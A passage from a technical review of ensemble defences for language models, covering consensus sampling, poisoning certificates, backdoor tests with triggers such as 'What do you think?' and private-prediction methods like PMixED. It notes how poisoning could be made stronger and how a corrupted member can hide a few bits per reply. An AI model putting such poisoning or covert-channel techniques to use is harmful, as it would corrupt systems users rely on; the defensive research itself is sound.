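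For example, a system might have three members and h = 2. If the members give an ordinary response probabilities of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, the two lowest average 0.025 and all three average 0.03, so the system accepts the response 0.025/0.03, or 83%, of the time. If a corrupted member gives its own response a probability of 0.9 and the other two give it 0.0001 each, the system accepts it about once in 3,000 tries.

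The proof starts with a single attempt, in which the system generates a given response with the average of the probabilities that all members give it. Multiplying by the acceptance probability cancels that average and leaves the average of the h lowest probabilities. That is at most the average over any h safe members, whatever the other members do. Over R attempts, the chance of an unsafe response is therefore at most R times the average chance for the h safest members. The bound holds for every prompt and any definition of "unsafe", and the developer doesn't need to know which members are safe.

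The same bound applies to members trained on shards. An attacker who poisons k examples leaves at least S − k members untouched, so the developer can set h to S − k. If each untouched member has a one in 10,000 chance of giving an unsafe response and R is 20, the ensemble's chance is at most 0.2%, however long the reply is. Kalai and colleagues note that a backdoor would have to be in more than S − h members to defeat the method. They expect less protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, because one jailbreak often works on many models.

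The procedure also limits how much a corrupted member can communicate through the output. Kalai and colleagues show that it is equivalent to one in which safe members write R responses and the corrupted members influence only which response, if any, the system outputs. With R = 20 there are 21 possible outcomes, so a corrupted member can pass on at most about 4.4 bits per reply. A hidden message could still get through over many replies.

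The drawback is that the system abstains if it accepts no response in R attempts. If Z is the chance that it accepts a response in one attempt, it abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R, which is 12% for Z = 0.1 and R = 20. Raising R lowers the abstention rate but weakens the safety bound. Kalai and colleagues prove that no method can improve one without worsening the other.

Z depends on how much probability the members assign to the same responses, and this overlap can be tiny for long texts. Suppose two members share 90% of their probability at each token, and each puts the other 10% on tokens to which the other member gives zero probability. Over 100 tokens, they share only 0.003%. Real models may overlap more, because a model will probably continue the punctuation style used in the first half of a text, even if it would otherwise use a different one. Kalai and colleagues still regard low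 overlap as the method's main limitation, and expect the method to work better for short or tightly specified answers, such as yes-or-no decisions and chemical formulas.

Their own test used images, which the model Janus-Pro-7B generates as sequences of tokens. Two of the three sources were ordinary, and the third invisibly hid a made-up 20-digit card number in each image. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned an image with a hidden number. It abstained on 37% of prompts when allowed one attempt and on none when allowed four. The conditions were favourable because the two ordinary sources were the same model and so agreed completely. The third source also gave its own image a probability of one, which made that image easy to reject.

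Narang and colleagues used consensus sampling as a baseline in their experiments on text, and it abstained far more often than token-level combination. In the experiment with the "Eagle:" and "Topaz:" prefixes, it abstained on all 64 requests, with up to 64 attempts at each. Almost every complete response began with a word that the other member would hardly ever use, so no response was likely under both. Token-level combination could drop the opening word and keep the rest.

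In the ensemble with five members trained on bad medical advice and one on good, consensus sampling answered 89 of 320 medical questions and gave two harmful answers. The base-relative minimum answered all 320 and gave five harmful answers. Consensus sampling was therefore no safer per answer, with 2.2% of its answers harmful compared with 1.6% for the base-relative minimum. In the experiment on hidden animal preferences, consensus sampling rarely abstained, probably because the answers were so short, but it kept more of the preference than the base-relative minimum did.

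Much of this abstention came from a cautious setting. Narang and colleagues assumed that only one member was safe, so any member could block a response. With one badly trained member out of four, the ensemble answered 2 of 80 medical questions under that setting. When they correctly assumed three safe members, it answered 78, and one answer was harmful. A developer may have to choose between these settings without knowing how many members are corrupted.

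Kalai and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce abstentions, neither of which they have tested on language models. The developer can multiply the acceptance probability by a fixed factor, such as eight, which weakens the safety bound by the same factor. The developer can also make the members' responses more alike, for example by having the large models write short hints and a small, trusted model write the response.

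## Certified lengths, attack tests and running costs

Almost all the measured certificates for generated text come from experiments by Ghitu and Wicker on models with one to four billion parameters. They certified the choice of a software tool against hundreds of poisoned examples, but for ordinary replies their stability certificates covered about eight tokens at best.

### Choosing a software tool

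An AI agent calls a software tool by writing a request in a fixed format. Ghitu and Wicker took 50,000 examples of such requests, covering 150 tools, from the public Toucan dataset and split them into 500 shards of 100. They fine-tuned one adapter for OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, on each shard. They then computed how many poisoned examples it would take to make the ensemble call a different tool.

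The median radius was 249. The largest possible radius is about 250, so in at least half of the tests nearly all 500 members must have called the same tool. A vote of 498 to 2, for example, has a radius of 249. Ghitu and Wicker describe this radius as resistance to an attacker who modifies 0.5% of the data, which is correct only for added or deleted examples. An edit counts as two changes, so the radius covers edits to only about 0.25% of the data.

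The ensemble called the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. The experiment did not include a single model trained on all 50,000 examples, so it does not show how much splitting the data reduced accuracy. The reduction could be substantial, because a member trained on 100 examples can't have seen all 150 tools.

The median also includes wrong calls, and Ghitu and Wicker do not report how many calls were both correct and certified. Their accuracy figure covers only the choice of tool, which makes the task close to ordinary classification. An attacker might leave the choice of tool unchanged and alter one of the tool's inputs, such as the account that receives a payment.

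### How much of a reply is certified

For free text, Ghitu and Wicker used HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which people marked the better of two replies to the same prompt. They split it into 20 shards and trained ensembles from three base models with direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. The ensemble members voted on every token at a temperature of 0.25.

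The table shows the share of prompts with a certified first token, followed by the average certified horizon in tokens.

| Model and voting rule | 1 poisoned example | 5 poisoned examples | 9 poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B, plain vote | 95%, 6.14 | 70%, 1.44 | 46%, 0.50 |
| OLMo-1B, run-off | 100%, 8.09 | 96%, 3.65 | 62%, 0.80 |
| Gemma2-2B, plain vote | 86%, 5.75 | 45%, 1.26 | 10%, 0.25 |
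| Gemma2-2B, run-off | 100%, 8.31 | 91%, 3.18 | 42%, 0.78 |
| Qwen1.5-4B, plain vote | 92%, 6.30 | 67%, 2.08 | 23%, 0.45 |
| Qwen1.5-4B, run-off | 100%, 7.96 | 95%, 4.52 | 54%, 1.30 |

The abstract's "8-token stability horizons" therefore apply only with a run-off and an attacker limited to one poisoned example. Eight tokens usually cover only part of the first sentence. With nine poisoned examples and a plain vote, OLMo-1B's average horizon is 0.50 tokens, counting the 54% of prompts with no certified token. On the other 46%, the horizon averages 1.1 tokens, so the certificate rarely extends past the first token.

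The run-off helps a lot, probably because its second round removes some of the sampling noise. Two members with nearly the same probabilities can draw different tokens in the first round, but they usually rank the two finalists the same way.

Even strong agreement gives short horizons. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani found that under greedy decoding all 128 of their members named the same token at 83.4% of positions. If the disagreements fell at random, an unbroken run of unanimous tokens would average only about five. Their members should also agree more than members trained on separate shards would, because their training data overlap. (The overlap also means that their design gives no poisoning certificate.)

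Applying the collective certificate to batches of 100 prompts raised OLMo-1B's average horizon under plain voting from 6.14 to 7.28 tokens when one example was poisoned. It made almost no difference when nine were poisoned.

### Certificates against an unsafe reply

Ghitu and Wicker tested validity with the same dataset. For each prompt, they used a helpful but potentially unsafe reply from the data as the text to avoid. They gave the ensemble's members the prompt and the first part of that reply, then computed how many poisoned examples it would take to make the ensemble choose the reply's next token. The validity horizon is meant to be the number of tokens before an attacker can succeed. It covers only that exact reply, not paraphrases.

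The next table shows the share of prompts on which the attacker can't produce the unsafe reply's first token, followed by the average validity horizon.

| Model and certificate | 1 poisoned example | 5 poisoned examples | 9 poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B, single prompts | 100%, 20.8 | 99%, 19.3 | 55%, 9.2 |
| OLMo-1B, collective | 100%, 26.1 | 100%, 25.0 | 99%, 22.9 |
| Gemma2-2B, single prompts | 100%, 20.5 | 99%, 18.5 | 26%, 8.2 |
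| Gemma2-2B, collective | 100%, 25.6 | 100%, 24.3 | 96%, 21.5 |
| Qwen1.5-4B, single prompts | 100%, 25.4 | 96%, 21.8 | 39%, 8.6 |
| Qwen1.5-4B, collective | 100%, 26.6 | 100%, 24.9 | 93%, 21.2 |

These horizons are suspiciously long. A run of 20 means that the ensemble failed to predict 20 tokens in a row of ordinary prose, even when given all the earlier ones. A model that would never suggest mixing bleach with ammonia will still usually complete the word "ammonia" once given the first fragment. In Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani's tests, GPT-2 predicted 38% of the tokens in Wikipedia articles without any fine-tuning. At that rate, 20 misses in a row would happen less than once in 10,000 attempts.

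The perfect scores for the first token are also odd. They imply that none of the three ensembles ever began a reply with the same token as the unsafe reply, although many safe and unsafe replies begin with words such as "I".

Both results could come from the error in the published formula, which returns the unwanted token's final vote count instead of the number of flips. If a token already has all 20 votes, its correct radius is 0, but the formula gives at least 10, so the token would count as certified at every budget in the table. It is unclear whether the code for the experiments has the same error. The printed definition of the horizon could also inflate the figures, because it takes the last position that passes the check, even if earlier positions fail.

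The collective results also need checking. With nine poisoned examples, the collective certificate raised OLMo-1B's first-token validity from 55% to 99%, but raised first-token stability by less than one percentage point. The printed program mistakenly counts only members already voting for the unwanted token as useful to the attacker, and this error alone could make most prompts look safe.

### Tests with a real backdoor

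Ghitu and Wicker also attacked their ensembles with a method from *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for poisoned preference data. The attacker adds the trigger "What do you think?" to the end of the prompt in some of the training pairs. A commercial language model then rewrites the preferred reply in each of those pairs to mention a target, such as Tesla. If the attack works, the trained model mentions Tesla when a prompt ends with the trigger. Attack success is how much more often the model mentions the target after the trigger than a model trained on clean data does.

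Ghitu and Wicker poisoned about 10% of the dataset and compared one model trained on all of it with an ensemble of 20 models. The table shows attack success at a temperature of 0.8, first for the single model and then for the ensemble.

| Model | Immigration | Trump | Starbucks | Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 15.7% → 0.0% | 47.0% → 1.9% | 37.1% → 3.0% | 48.9% → 5.7% |
| Gemma2-2B | 3.3% → 0.4% | 5.9% → 1.6% | 8.4% → 0.9% | 13.3% → 1.1% |
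| Qwen1.5-4B | 40.5% → 2.9% | 32.3% → 1.5% | 11.9% → 0.2% | 31.1% → 1.9% |

The ensemble also did better in all 12 comparisons at a temperature of 0.25. In the worst case, OLMo-1B with Tesla, the trigger no longer had an effect. The ensemble mentioned Tesla about six percentage points more often than a clean ensemble did, whether or not the trigger was present.

The certificates can't explain this result. According to Fu and colleagues, HH-RLHF has 160,800 training pairs, so poisoning 10% of them affects about 16,000 pairs, or roughly 800 per shard. The poison therefore reached all 20 members, while a certificate for 20 members covers at most about ten.

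One likely reason is that each member trained on far less poison. To keep total training equal, Ghitu and Wicker trained the single model for 5,000 steps and each member for 250. At the 80 examples per step used for OLMo-1B, each model went through its own data about 2.5 times. The single model processed poisoned examples about 40,000 times in total, and each member about 2,000 times.

The strength of an attack may depend on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found evidence for this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the attack's success. If preference training works the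 same way, splitting the data into 20 shards weakens the attack on each member because each shard contains fewer poisoned examples, even though they still make up a tenth of it.

The training schedule also differed. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, rose gradually over the first 100 steps, which made up 2% of the single model's training but 40% of each member's. This difference probably mattered little, because the rate averages about half its peak both during this warm-up and during the decline that follows.

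Less training is probably not the whole explanation. When Souly and colleagues trained models from scratch, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after a trigger, but 100 were not. If the same threshold applied here, 800 poisoned pairs per shard would have been more than enough. But inserting a brand name through preference data is a different kind of backdoor and may take more examples.

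Voting could also have suppressed the target. The poisoned replies mention Tesla wherever it fits, so members that have all learned the backdoor may mention it at different points. "Tesla" wins a vote only if enough members choose it at the same position. Taking the most popular of 20 sampled tokens also favours likely tokens, much as lowering the temperature does. For the single OLMo-1B model, lowering the temperature from 0.8 to 0.25 reduced attack success with Tesla from 48.9% to 34.2%. Comparing the ensemble with greedy decoding of the single model would show how much of the ensemble's advantage comes from this effect.

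Testing the members one at a time would be the simplest way to separate the explanations, but Ghitu and Wicker report no such test. If individual members often mention Tesla after the trigger, voting explains most of the resistance. If they rarely do, a single model trained for 250 steps might have resisted the attack equally well. Voting can't be expected to remove a behaviour that most members have learned thoroughly. In Narang and colleagues' experiments, a quorum of three gave 36 bad medical answers out of 80 when three of the four members had learned to give such advice.

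The attack could also have been stronger. Fu and colleagues tried eight triggers on Llama-3-8B with Tesla as the target. The trigger "What do you think?" succeeded 5.6% of the time, while the out-of-place word "SUDO" succeeded 96.6% of the time. An attacker who knew about the voting could also put the target at the start of every poisoned reply, so that the members' votes would coincide.

Ghitu and Wicker conclude from their certificates that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example replies, is much more secure than preference training. But they tested supervised fine-tuning with 500 shards and a choice among tools, and preference training with 20 shards and free text. Fu and colleagues found the opposite for single models. When they moved the poison from preference training to supervised fine-tuning, average attack success on the small model Phi-2 rose from 3.6% to 86.4%.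 A certificate for an ensemble measures how much its members agree, and they can agree strongly even if each one is easy to poison.

### Larger models

No other group seems to have replicated these certificates, and none seem to exist for ensembles of larger language models. Narang and colleagues used models with seven and eight billion parameters but measured only behaviour.

Larger members would not necessarily be harder to poison. Fu and colleagues poisoned 3% of HH-RLHF and found average attack success of 0.7% for Yi-1.5-9B, 78% for Qwen-2.5-14B and 54% for Qwen-2.5-32B. The three models that Ghitu and Wicker later used had averages of 10%, 11% and 37%, so the ensemble defence has not yet been tested against this attack on the most vulnerable models.

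### Running costs

Training an ensemble need not take more compute than training one model, since the members can divide the same number of training steps between them. Ghitu and Wicker report that one graphics processor can train and deploy 500 tool-calling members in under two hours.

Generating text takes much more computation. On that processor, the model without fine-tuning took 0.3 seconds to answer a tool-calling request, while the 500 members took 150 seconds running one after another. Running them all at once would cut the delay to about 0.3 seconds but require far more hardware for the same total computation.

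Ghitu and Wicker also tried adapting only the last three of the model's 16 layers. The first 13 layers are then identical in every member, so the system can compute them once for all 500. This reduces the number of layer computations from 8,000 to 1,513, a factor of 5.3, which is close to the measured speed-up of up to 5.9 times. A request still takes about 25 seconds. Accuracy fell from 67% to 54%, and the median radius from 249 to 163.

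Batching is more effective when the members are small. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani ran 128 adapters on GPT-2-small, which has 124 million parameters, as one batch on an Nvidia H100 processor. Each token took 29.7 milliseconds, compared with 5.9 for a single model. Running the adapters one after another would have taken about 25 times as long as the batch. Memory use peaked at only 2.23 gigabytes because the adapters share one copy of the base model.

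The fivefold slowdown probably understates how much extra computing capacity a busy service would need. A processor running one small model for one user has a lot of idle capacity that the other 127 members can use. A commercial server normally fills that capacity with other users' requests, so each request to the ensemble could displace many ordinary ones. Distilling the ensemble into a single student model avoids this extra load, but the certificates do not apply to the student.

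## Mixtures that limit what the output reveals about training records

Private prediction limits what a reader of the generated text can learn about the training examples. It uses the same kind of ensemble as a vote certificate, which limits how far a few training examples can change the text. In the basic attack, membership inference, an attacker who has a particular record, such as one patient's file, uses the system's output to guess whether that record was in the training data.

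### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the standard protection against such attacks. It compares what a system would output after training on two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one record. The system satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set O of possible outputs,

Pr[output from D is in O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[output from D′ is in O] + δ.

A small ε means the record hardly affects the output. The second number, δ, allows for rare exceptions and is usually about one in 100,000.

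*Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas, 2026) gives a formula that converts ε into a limit on membership inference. If a record had an even chance of being in the training data, an attacker can correctly guess whether it was there at most 52.5% of the time at ε = 0.1 and 73.1% at ε = 1. At ε = 8, a common setting in experiments with language models, the limit is 99.97%. A system with ε = 8 may still resist real attacks, but the proof guarantees almost no protection.

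The definition covers every pair of datasets, including poisoned ones, in which an attacker has planted training examples. *Truth Serum* (2022) shows that such poisoning can make a model leak more about other people's records.

Systems that generate text usually keep their accounts in Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. For next-token distributions P and Q and an order α above 1, it is

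D_α(P‖Q) = log( Σ P(v)^α / Q(v)^(α−1) ) / (α − 1),

where the sum runs over all tokens v. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on its notes. After "The patient takes", the fine-tuned model gives "lithium" a probability of 0.6 and "aspirin" 0.4, while a public model gives them 0.1 and 0.9. At α = 2, the divergence of the fine-tuned model from the public one is log(0.6²/0.1 + 0.4²/0.9), or 1.33. In the other direction it is 0.71, and privacy accounts use the larger number. Rényi divergence is convenient because the costs of successive outputs simply add up, and the developer can convert the total into ε and δ at the end.

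A developer can apply differential privacy during training or at the output. The usual training method, DP-SGD, limits each example's effect on every training step and adds noise. The finished weights are private, so the model can generate any amount of text without further privacy loss. Applying differential privacy at the output, called private prediction, avoids adding noise to millions of weights that users never see, but every output uses up some of the privacy budget.

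### From noisy votes to mixtures

PATE, a method from 2016, trains classifiers on disjoint shards and adds random noise to their vote counts. One record can change at most one vote. For example, 50 classifiers might cast 30 votes for "cat", 12 for "dog" and 8 for other labels. If PATE adds noise with a standard deviation of five votes to each count, "cat" still beats "dog" more than 99% of the time, while the effect of any single vote is hard to detect. PATE uses the noisy results to label public data, then trains a student model on those labels. Users can query the student model without limit. A 2018 refinement counts less privacy loss for a query when the vote is lopsided and gives no answer when the vote is close.

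Noisy votes work badly for text because the vocabulary is large. With 50,000 tokens and the same noise, the largest boost to any token without votes would typically be about 21, which is close enough to 30 that a nonsensical token would sometimes win. When Ginart and colleagues adapted PATE's refined voting rule to GPT-2, it did no better than the public model, even with the whole privacy budget available for a single token.

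SubMix needs no added noise, because drawing each token at random already hides much about the training records. It divides each shard in half and trains a model on each half. No user's text is in both halves, so if the two models' predictions differ greatly, one of them may have memorised something. SubMix mixes their predictions with those of the public model, giving the private models less weight the more they disagree. It also calculates how much the final distribution would change without each shard and subtracts that amount from the shard's privacy budget. When any shard's budget runs out, the public model supplies all further tokens.

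Ginart and colleagues measured quality by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts real text. On Wikipedia articles, the public model scored 37.5 and ordinary fine-tuning lowered this to 20.0. SubMix scored 26.9 over 1,024 tokens, about 60% of the improvement from fine-tuning. Its budget of ε = 2 is a Rényi divergence at α = 2, which is less strict than an ordinary ε of 2. By the conversion formula they cite, it corresponds to an ordinary ε of about 13.5 when δ is one in 100,000.

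The practical protection was better than that number suggests. In one test attack, each user's text was "My number is:" followed by a code of random digits, and at least 90% of the codes that an unprotected model generated were real users' codes. SubMix stopped the attack for codes of two to five digits even at ε = 100, where the formal guarantee is meaningless.

SubMix cannot guarantee in advance how many next-token queries it will answer, and when it stops depends on the private data. Ginart and colleagues had to define a looser notion of privacy, called operational privacy, to allow for this.

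### How PMixED generates a token

Flemings and colleagues designed PMixED to give a standard guarantee for a number of tokens fixed in advance. The developer chooses this number, T, and a total budget ε_G, measured as a Rényi divergence, that must cover all T tokens.

1. **Train.** The developer splits the private data into N disjoint shards and fine-tunes one member on each.
2. **Select.** For each token, the system includes each member with a fixed probability q. If it selects none, the public model answers alone.
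3. **Pull back.** The system mixes each selected member's prediction with the public model's. It gives the member as much weight as possible without letting the mixture diverge from the public prediction by more than a set limit, in either direction.
4. **Average.** The system averages the mixtures.
5. **Sample.** It draws the next token from the average.

Random selection reduces how much each token can reveal about the training records, because an attacker does not know which members took part. In their main experiments, Flemings and colleagues used 80 members and a selection probability of 3%, so an average of 2.4 members contributed to each token, and about 9% of tokens came from the public model alone.

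PMixED must draw each token at random because its proof relies on the uncertainty in sampling, whereas vote certificates require deterministic decoding. Flemings and colleagues leave greedy decoding for PMixED to future work.

With ε = 8 and 1,024 tokens, PMixED reached a perplexity of 31.95 on Wikipedia text, against 38.63 for the public model and 25.11 for ordinary fine-tuning. DP-SGD's perplexity was about one point higher at the same ε. PMixED's guarantee is also broader because it hides the presence of an entire shard, which protects all of one person's texts together if they are in the same shard. The DP-SGD baseline protected only single examples.

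### Why longer outputs stay closer to the public model

Each token may use ε_G/T of the budget. Without random selection, the limit on how far a member may diverge from the public model is

log(1 + N(e^((α−1)ε_G/T) − 1)) / (4(α − 1)).

The limit is looser than the token's share of the budget because one member supplies only 1/N of the average. The following table applies this limit to the hospital example, with 20 members, α = 2 and a total budget of 2.

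| | 100 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Budget per token | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| Largest divergence allowed for a member | 0.085 | 0.001 |
| Weight of the member's own prediction | 17.9% | 1.9% |
| Probability of "lithium" after mixing | 18.9% | 10.9% |

The member gave "lithium" a probability of 60%, and the public model gave it 10%. If the budget has to cover 10,000 tokens, almost nothing the member learned reaches the output. This holds even if all 20 members give "lithium" 60%, because PMixED measures each member's distance from the public model and doesn't account for whether the members agree.

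A longer output needs a tighter limit on each token because every token can add a little evidence about whether a record was in the data, and many tokens together can identify a record that no single token would. The stability radius of a reply, by contrast, is the smallest radius among its tokens, so nothing accumulates from one token to the next.

A vote without noise is not differentially private, even if its radius is large on some prompts, because differential privacy has to cover every prompt. If every token in a reply has a radius of at least 2, deleting any single record would leave that reply unchanged. But the radius depends on the prompt, and an attacker can search for prompts on which the vote is nearly tied. One record can then decide the token, so the output reveals information about that record.

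Differential privacy limits how far any one record can shift the output probabilities, so it also gives a statistical guarantee against small numbers of poisoned examples. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) notes this connection, and *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) studies it for backdoors. The guarantee weakens with each additional poisoned record, and it does not imply that the data is clean or that any particular token would stay the same.

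### Charging only for what a token reveals

PMixED deducts each token's full share of the budget, which is usually far too much. In the 100-token example, if all 20 members make the same prediction, removing one changes nothing, yet PMixED still deducts 0.02 for the token. If only one member gives "lithium" 60% and the other 19 match the public model, removing that member changes the average by a divergence of only 0.0002, about a ninetieth of the amount deducted.

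*Adaptively Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram, 2024) replaces the fixed privacy loss with this direct calculation. Its system, AdaPMixED, removes each member in turn, finds the largest resulting change and counts that as the privacy loss. Before this, it screens each token by mixing a tiny amount of the private prediction into the public one, adding noise and measuring the difference from the public prediction. If the difference is large, the system uses the public prediction alone, because PMixED would have had to move the private prediction nearly all the way back to it anyway.

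On Wikipedia text, AdaPMixED made 99,840 predictions at ε = 5.25 with a perplexity of 29.99, compared with 32.53 for DP-SGD at ε = 8. PMixED would have been identical to the public model over that many predictions. Nearly all the gain comes from the new accounting. In a test of 9,728 predictions, PMixED used ε = 4.40, and AdaPMixED used 0.96 without screening and 0.92 with it.

This guarantee is weaker than PMixED's, whose privacy budget holds for any prompts. The ε of 5.25 applies only to one particular run. The developer learns ε only after generating the text, and because ε depends on the private data, publishing it would leak information unless the developer adds noise to it. Stopping generation when ε reaches a limit would also leak some information.

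### Noise that depends on disagreement

Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani use another definition, PAC privacy, which measures how much an output reveals on average about a secret drawn from a known distribution. In their system, the secret is which of the 128 overlapping training sets is the real one. Each of the 2,064 records is in half of these sets, so an attacker who sees no output has a 50% chance of correctly guessing whether a given record was used.

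The system trains a model on each set and picks one at random to be the real one for as long as the system is in use. For each token, the public model lists its 200 most probable candidates, and all 128 models vote for a token from that list, using shared random numbers. If the vote is unanimous, the system outputs the winner. Otherwise it adds noise to the real model's vote and outputs the token with the highest noisy score among those that at least one model named. The other 127 models determine the amount of noise, but their votes do not count towards a majority.

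A unanimous vote needs no noise because the output would have been the same whichever model was real. Greedy decoding produced unanimous votes at 83.4% of positions.

An attacker can still combine clues from many tokens. Zhu and colleagues, who developed the underlying method for classifiers, solved this by having the system track what an attacker could have inferred so far about which model is real and use that estimate to recalculate the noise for each output. They proved that the total mutual information, which measures how much the outputs reveal about the secret on average, is then at most the budget per output times the number of outputs, even when users choose their queries to extract as much as possible.

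PAC budgets therefore add up over tokens too, but a strict budget harms predictions much less than it does in PMixED. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani set the budget per token as low as 2^−32, which limits the success rate of membership inference to 51.08% after a million tokens. At that budget, the noise had a typical standard deviation of about 21,000, while the real model's vote counts as 1, so whenever the models disagreed, the system in effect chose at random among the tokens they had named, usually two. It still predicted 30.6% of tokens correctly, compared with 30.7% without noise.

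The random choice did so little harm because in 70% of disagreements no model had named the correct token. In the rest, the majority was right only about half the time. On an easier task, where the majority is usually right, the same noise would do more harm.

The method also gives a single model that disagrees with the rest far more influence than a vote would. If 127 models predict one token and one model predicts another, a strict budget makes the two tokens about equally likely to appear. An attacker who corrupted one model could exploit this wherever the others agree, if the attacker's token was among the public model's 200 candidates.

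### Comparison with PMixED

Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani compared the two systems on the same articles, with both limited to a membership-inference success rate of 73.1%, which corresponds to ε = 1. The table shows how much of each ensemble's improvement over the public model remained after privacy protection. PMixED has two columns because there are two ways to convert ε into its internal budget. PMixED's own software uses the stricter conversion.

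| Tokens covered | PAC-private | PMixED, generous budget | PMixED, strict budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98.4% | 55.7% | 33.0% |
| 10,000 | 98.1% | 19.3% | 8.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 98.0% | 3.0% | 0.9% |

The decline in the PMixed columns matches the arithmetic above. With its best settings, PMixed also selected members less often as the number of tokens grew, to stay within budget. Even under the generous conversion, the public model alone answered 19% of queries at 100 tokens and 85% at a million.

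The size of the gap depends partly on the setup. With only 2,048 articles, PMixED could have at most 32 shards of about 64 articles each, whereas its designers used 80 shards of a much larger corpus. Each PAC-private model trained on about half of the articles. The comparison also leaves out AdaPMixED, which was built to fix this weakness. Since both systems used GPT-2 and a single corpus, the result is weak evidence of how the methods would compare on larger models.

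Two systems with the same limit on membership inference can still offer different guarantees. Differential privacy holds for every dataset, even against an attacker who knows all the other records. The PAC guarantee is an average over the 128 possible training sets and assumes that the attacker has no outside information about which one is real. An attacker who knew how the records were assigned, and who learned from another source whether the records of about ten particular people were used, could usually identify the real set and so learn whether everyone else's records were used, without making any queries. PMixED's guarantee also hides a whole shard, so the comparison penalizes it for protection that the other system does not offer.

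Greedy decoding produces repetitive text, which makes the loss of quality from privacy look smaller than it is, especially in longer outputs. As outputs grew from 16 to 256 tokens, the share of unanimous votes rose from 82.5% to 96.1%, and the apparent loss, measured by perplexity, fell from 13–19% to 6–9%. At 256 tokens, 83% of three-token sequences were repeats. With sampling from shared random numbers, the apparent loss no longer shrank with length.

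### When a memorised string still appears

Hiding whether a record was in the training data may not keep its contents out of the output. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani tested this with planted records called canaries, each containing a secret token. The models did not memorise the canaries on their own. Even in a separate trial with 4,096 repetitions, the secret token never became a model's first choice. The experimenters therefore forced the 64 models whose training sets contained a canary to vote for its secret token, and left the other 64 unchanged.

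Without noise, the secret token almost always appeared when the real model's training set contained the canary and almost never when it did not, so an attacker could tell whether the canary was in the set. At a budget of 2^−16 per token, the secret token appeared in 49–51% of trials when the canary was in the real training set and in 51% when it was not. An attacker learned nothing measurable about membership but still saw the secret about half the time.

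Each trial released only one token. A ten-token secret would be released in full only if the correct token were drawn ten times in a row, which has a probability of about one in a thousand if the other models always agree on a single alternative. That probability is still far too high when the secret is a private phone number.

Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani conclude that protection against inference is not protection of content, and suggest that this applies beyond their method, but the conclusion needs qualifying for differential privacy. The PAC guarantee compares possible choices of the real model, and 64 of the 128 models were trained on the canary whichever one is real. Differential privacy compares the system with one trained without the record. Such a system would have almost no chance of producing a random nine-digit number, so at ε = 1 the system trained on the record can produce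 it with a probability of at most about δ. Ginart and colleagues likewise prove that differential privacy is enough to prevent the extraction of rare strings. The protection weakens if the same secret is in many records, or if ε is large.

### Dividing prompts instead of training data

PATE-style text generation needs more than 30 models in memory at once, according to *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to private synthetic data. Much of the later work avoids this by putting the private text into prompts and running a single pretrained model many times.

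In *Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation* (2024), Amin, Bie and colleagues sort private texts into batches of about 250 and prompt the same model once for each text, asking it to write something similar. At each position, the system limits the range of each prompt's token scores, averages the scores over the batch and samples one token, which it appends to all the prompts. This produces a new text that resembles the batch as a whole. The system needs no fine-tuning, so it can begin producing text within minutes.

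The privacy loss still adds up over tokens. With Amin and colleagues' typical settings and δ at one in a million, generating 100 tokens from one batch gives an ε of about 1.1, and 10,000 tokens gives about 12.5. The underlying privacy loss grows a hundredfold, but when it is small, ε grows roughly with its square root. Losses from separate batches do not add together, because each private text is in only one batch. Amin and colleagues could therefore generate thousands of examples, while earlier methods of this kind had produced fewer than ten.

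The system also uses less privacy budget on predictable tokens. It runs a second prompt that contains no private text, and whenever the two prompts' predictions are close, it draws the token from the public prediction. The private comparison uses budget only when it finds a difference. This works especially well for structured data, in which brackets and field names are easy to predict. On film records at ε = 1, it raised the number of records generated from 94 to 893, and the share with a valid structure from 74% to 93%.

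Averaging over unrelated texts produces bland results. Amin, Avestimehr and colleagues (2025), in *Clustering and Median Aggregation Improve Differentially Private Inference*, therefore group similar texts into the same batch and replace the average score with the median. When the predictions in a batch are nearly identical, removing one text hardly changes the median, so generating the token causes less privacy loss. As with AdaPMixED, the reduction depends on the private data, and the developer knows the total privacy loss only after generation. *InvisibleInk* (2025) also generates text from private prompts, and found that the best sampling settings were similar to those for ordinary generation.

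Synthetic text also avoids the limit on queries, because a developer can use the privacy budget once and reuse the result. *Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Mori, Kakizaki and colleagues, 2025) rewrites a private document collection in this way, and a chatbot then searches the rewritten version instead of the original. Answering more questions causes no further privacy loss. However, a chatbot needs specific facts, which averaging tends to remove. The method groups documents by shared keywords so that each batch covers a narrow topic, but a fact found in only one document should still be lost, because differential privacy is meant to hide such facts.

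## How harmful text can follow a certified prefix

A certified horizon ends at the first narrow vote, and that vote can decide what the whole reply means. Suppose a user asks an ensemble of 20 members whether it is safe to clean a kitchen with bleach and ammonia together. It isn't, because the mixture gives off toxic gas. The reply begins "Mixing bleach and ammonia indoors is", and each of these six tokens wins by at least five votes, so an attacker with one poisoned example cannot change any of them. At the seventh token, nine members vote for "not", eight for "safe" and three for "dangerous". The twelve members that would warn the user split over the wording, so "not" leads "safe" by only one vote.

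### One changed word

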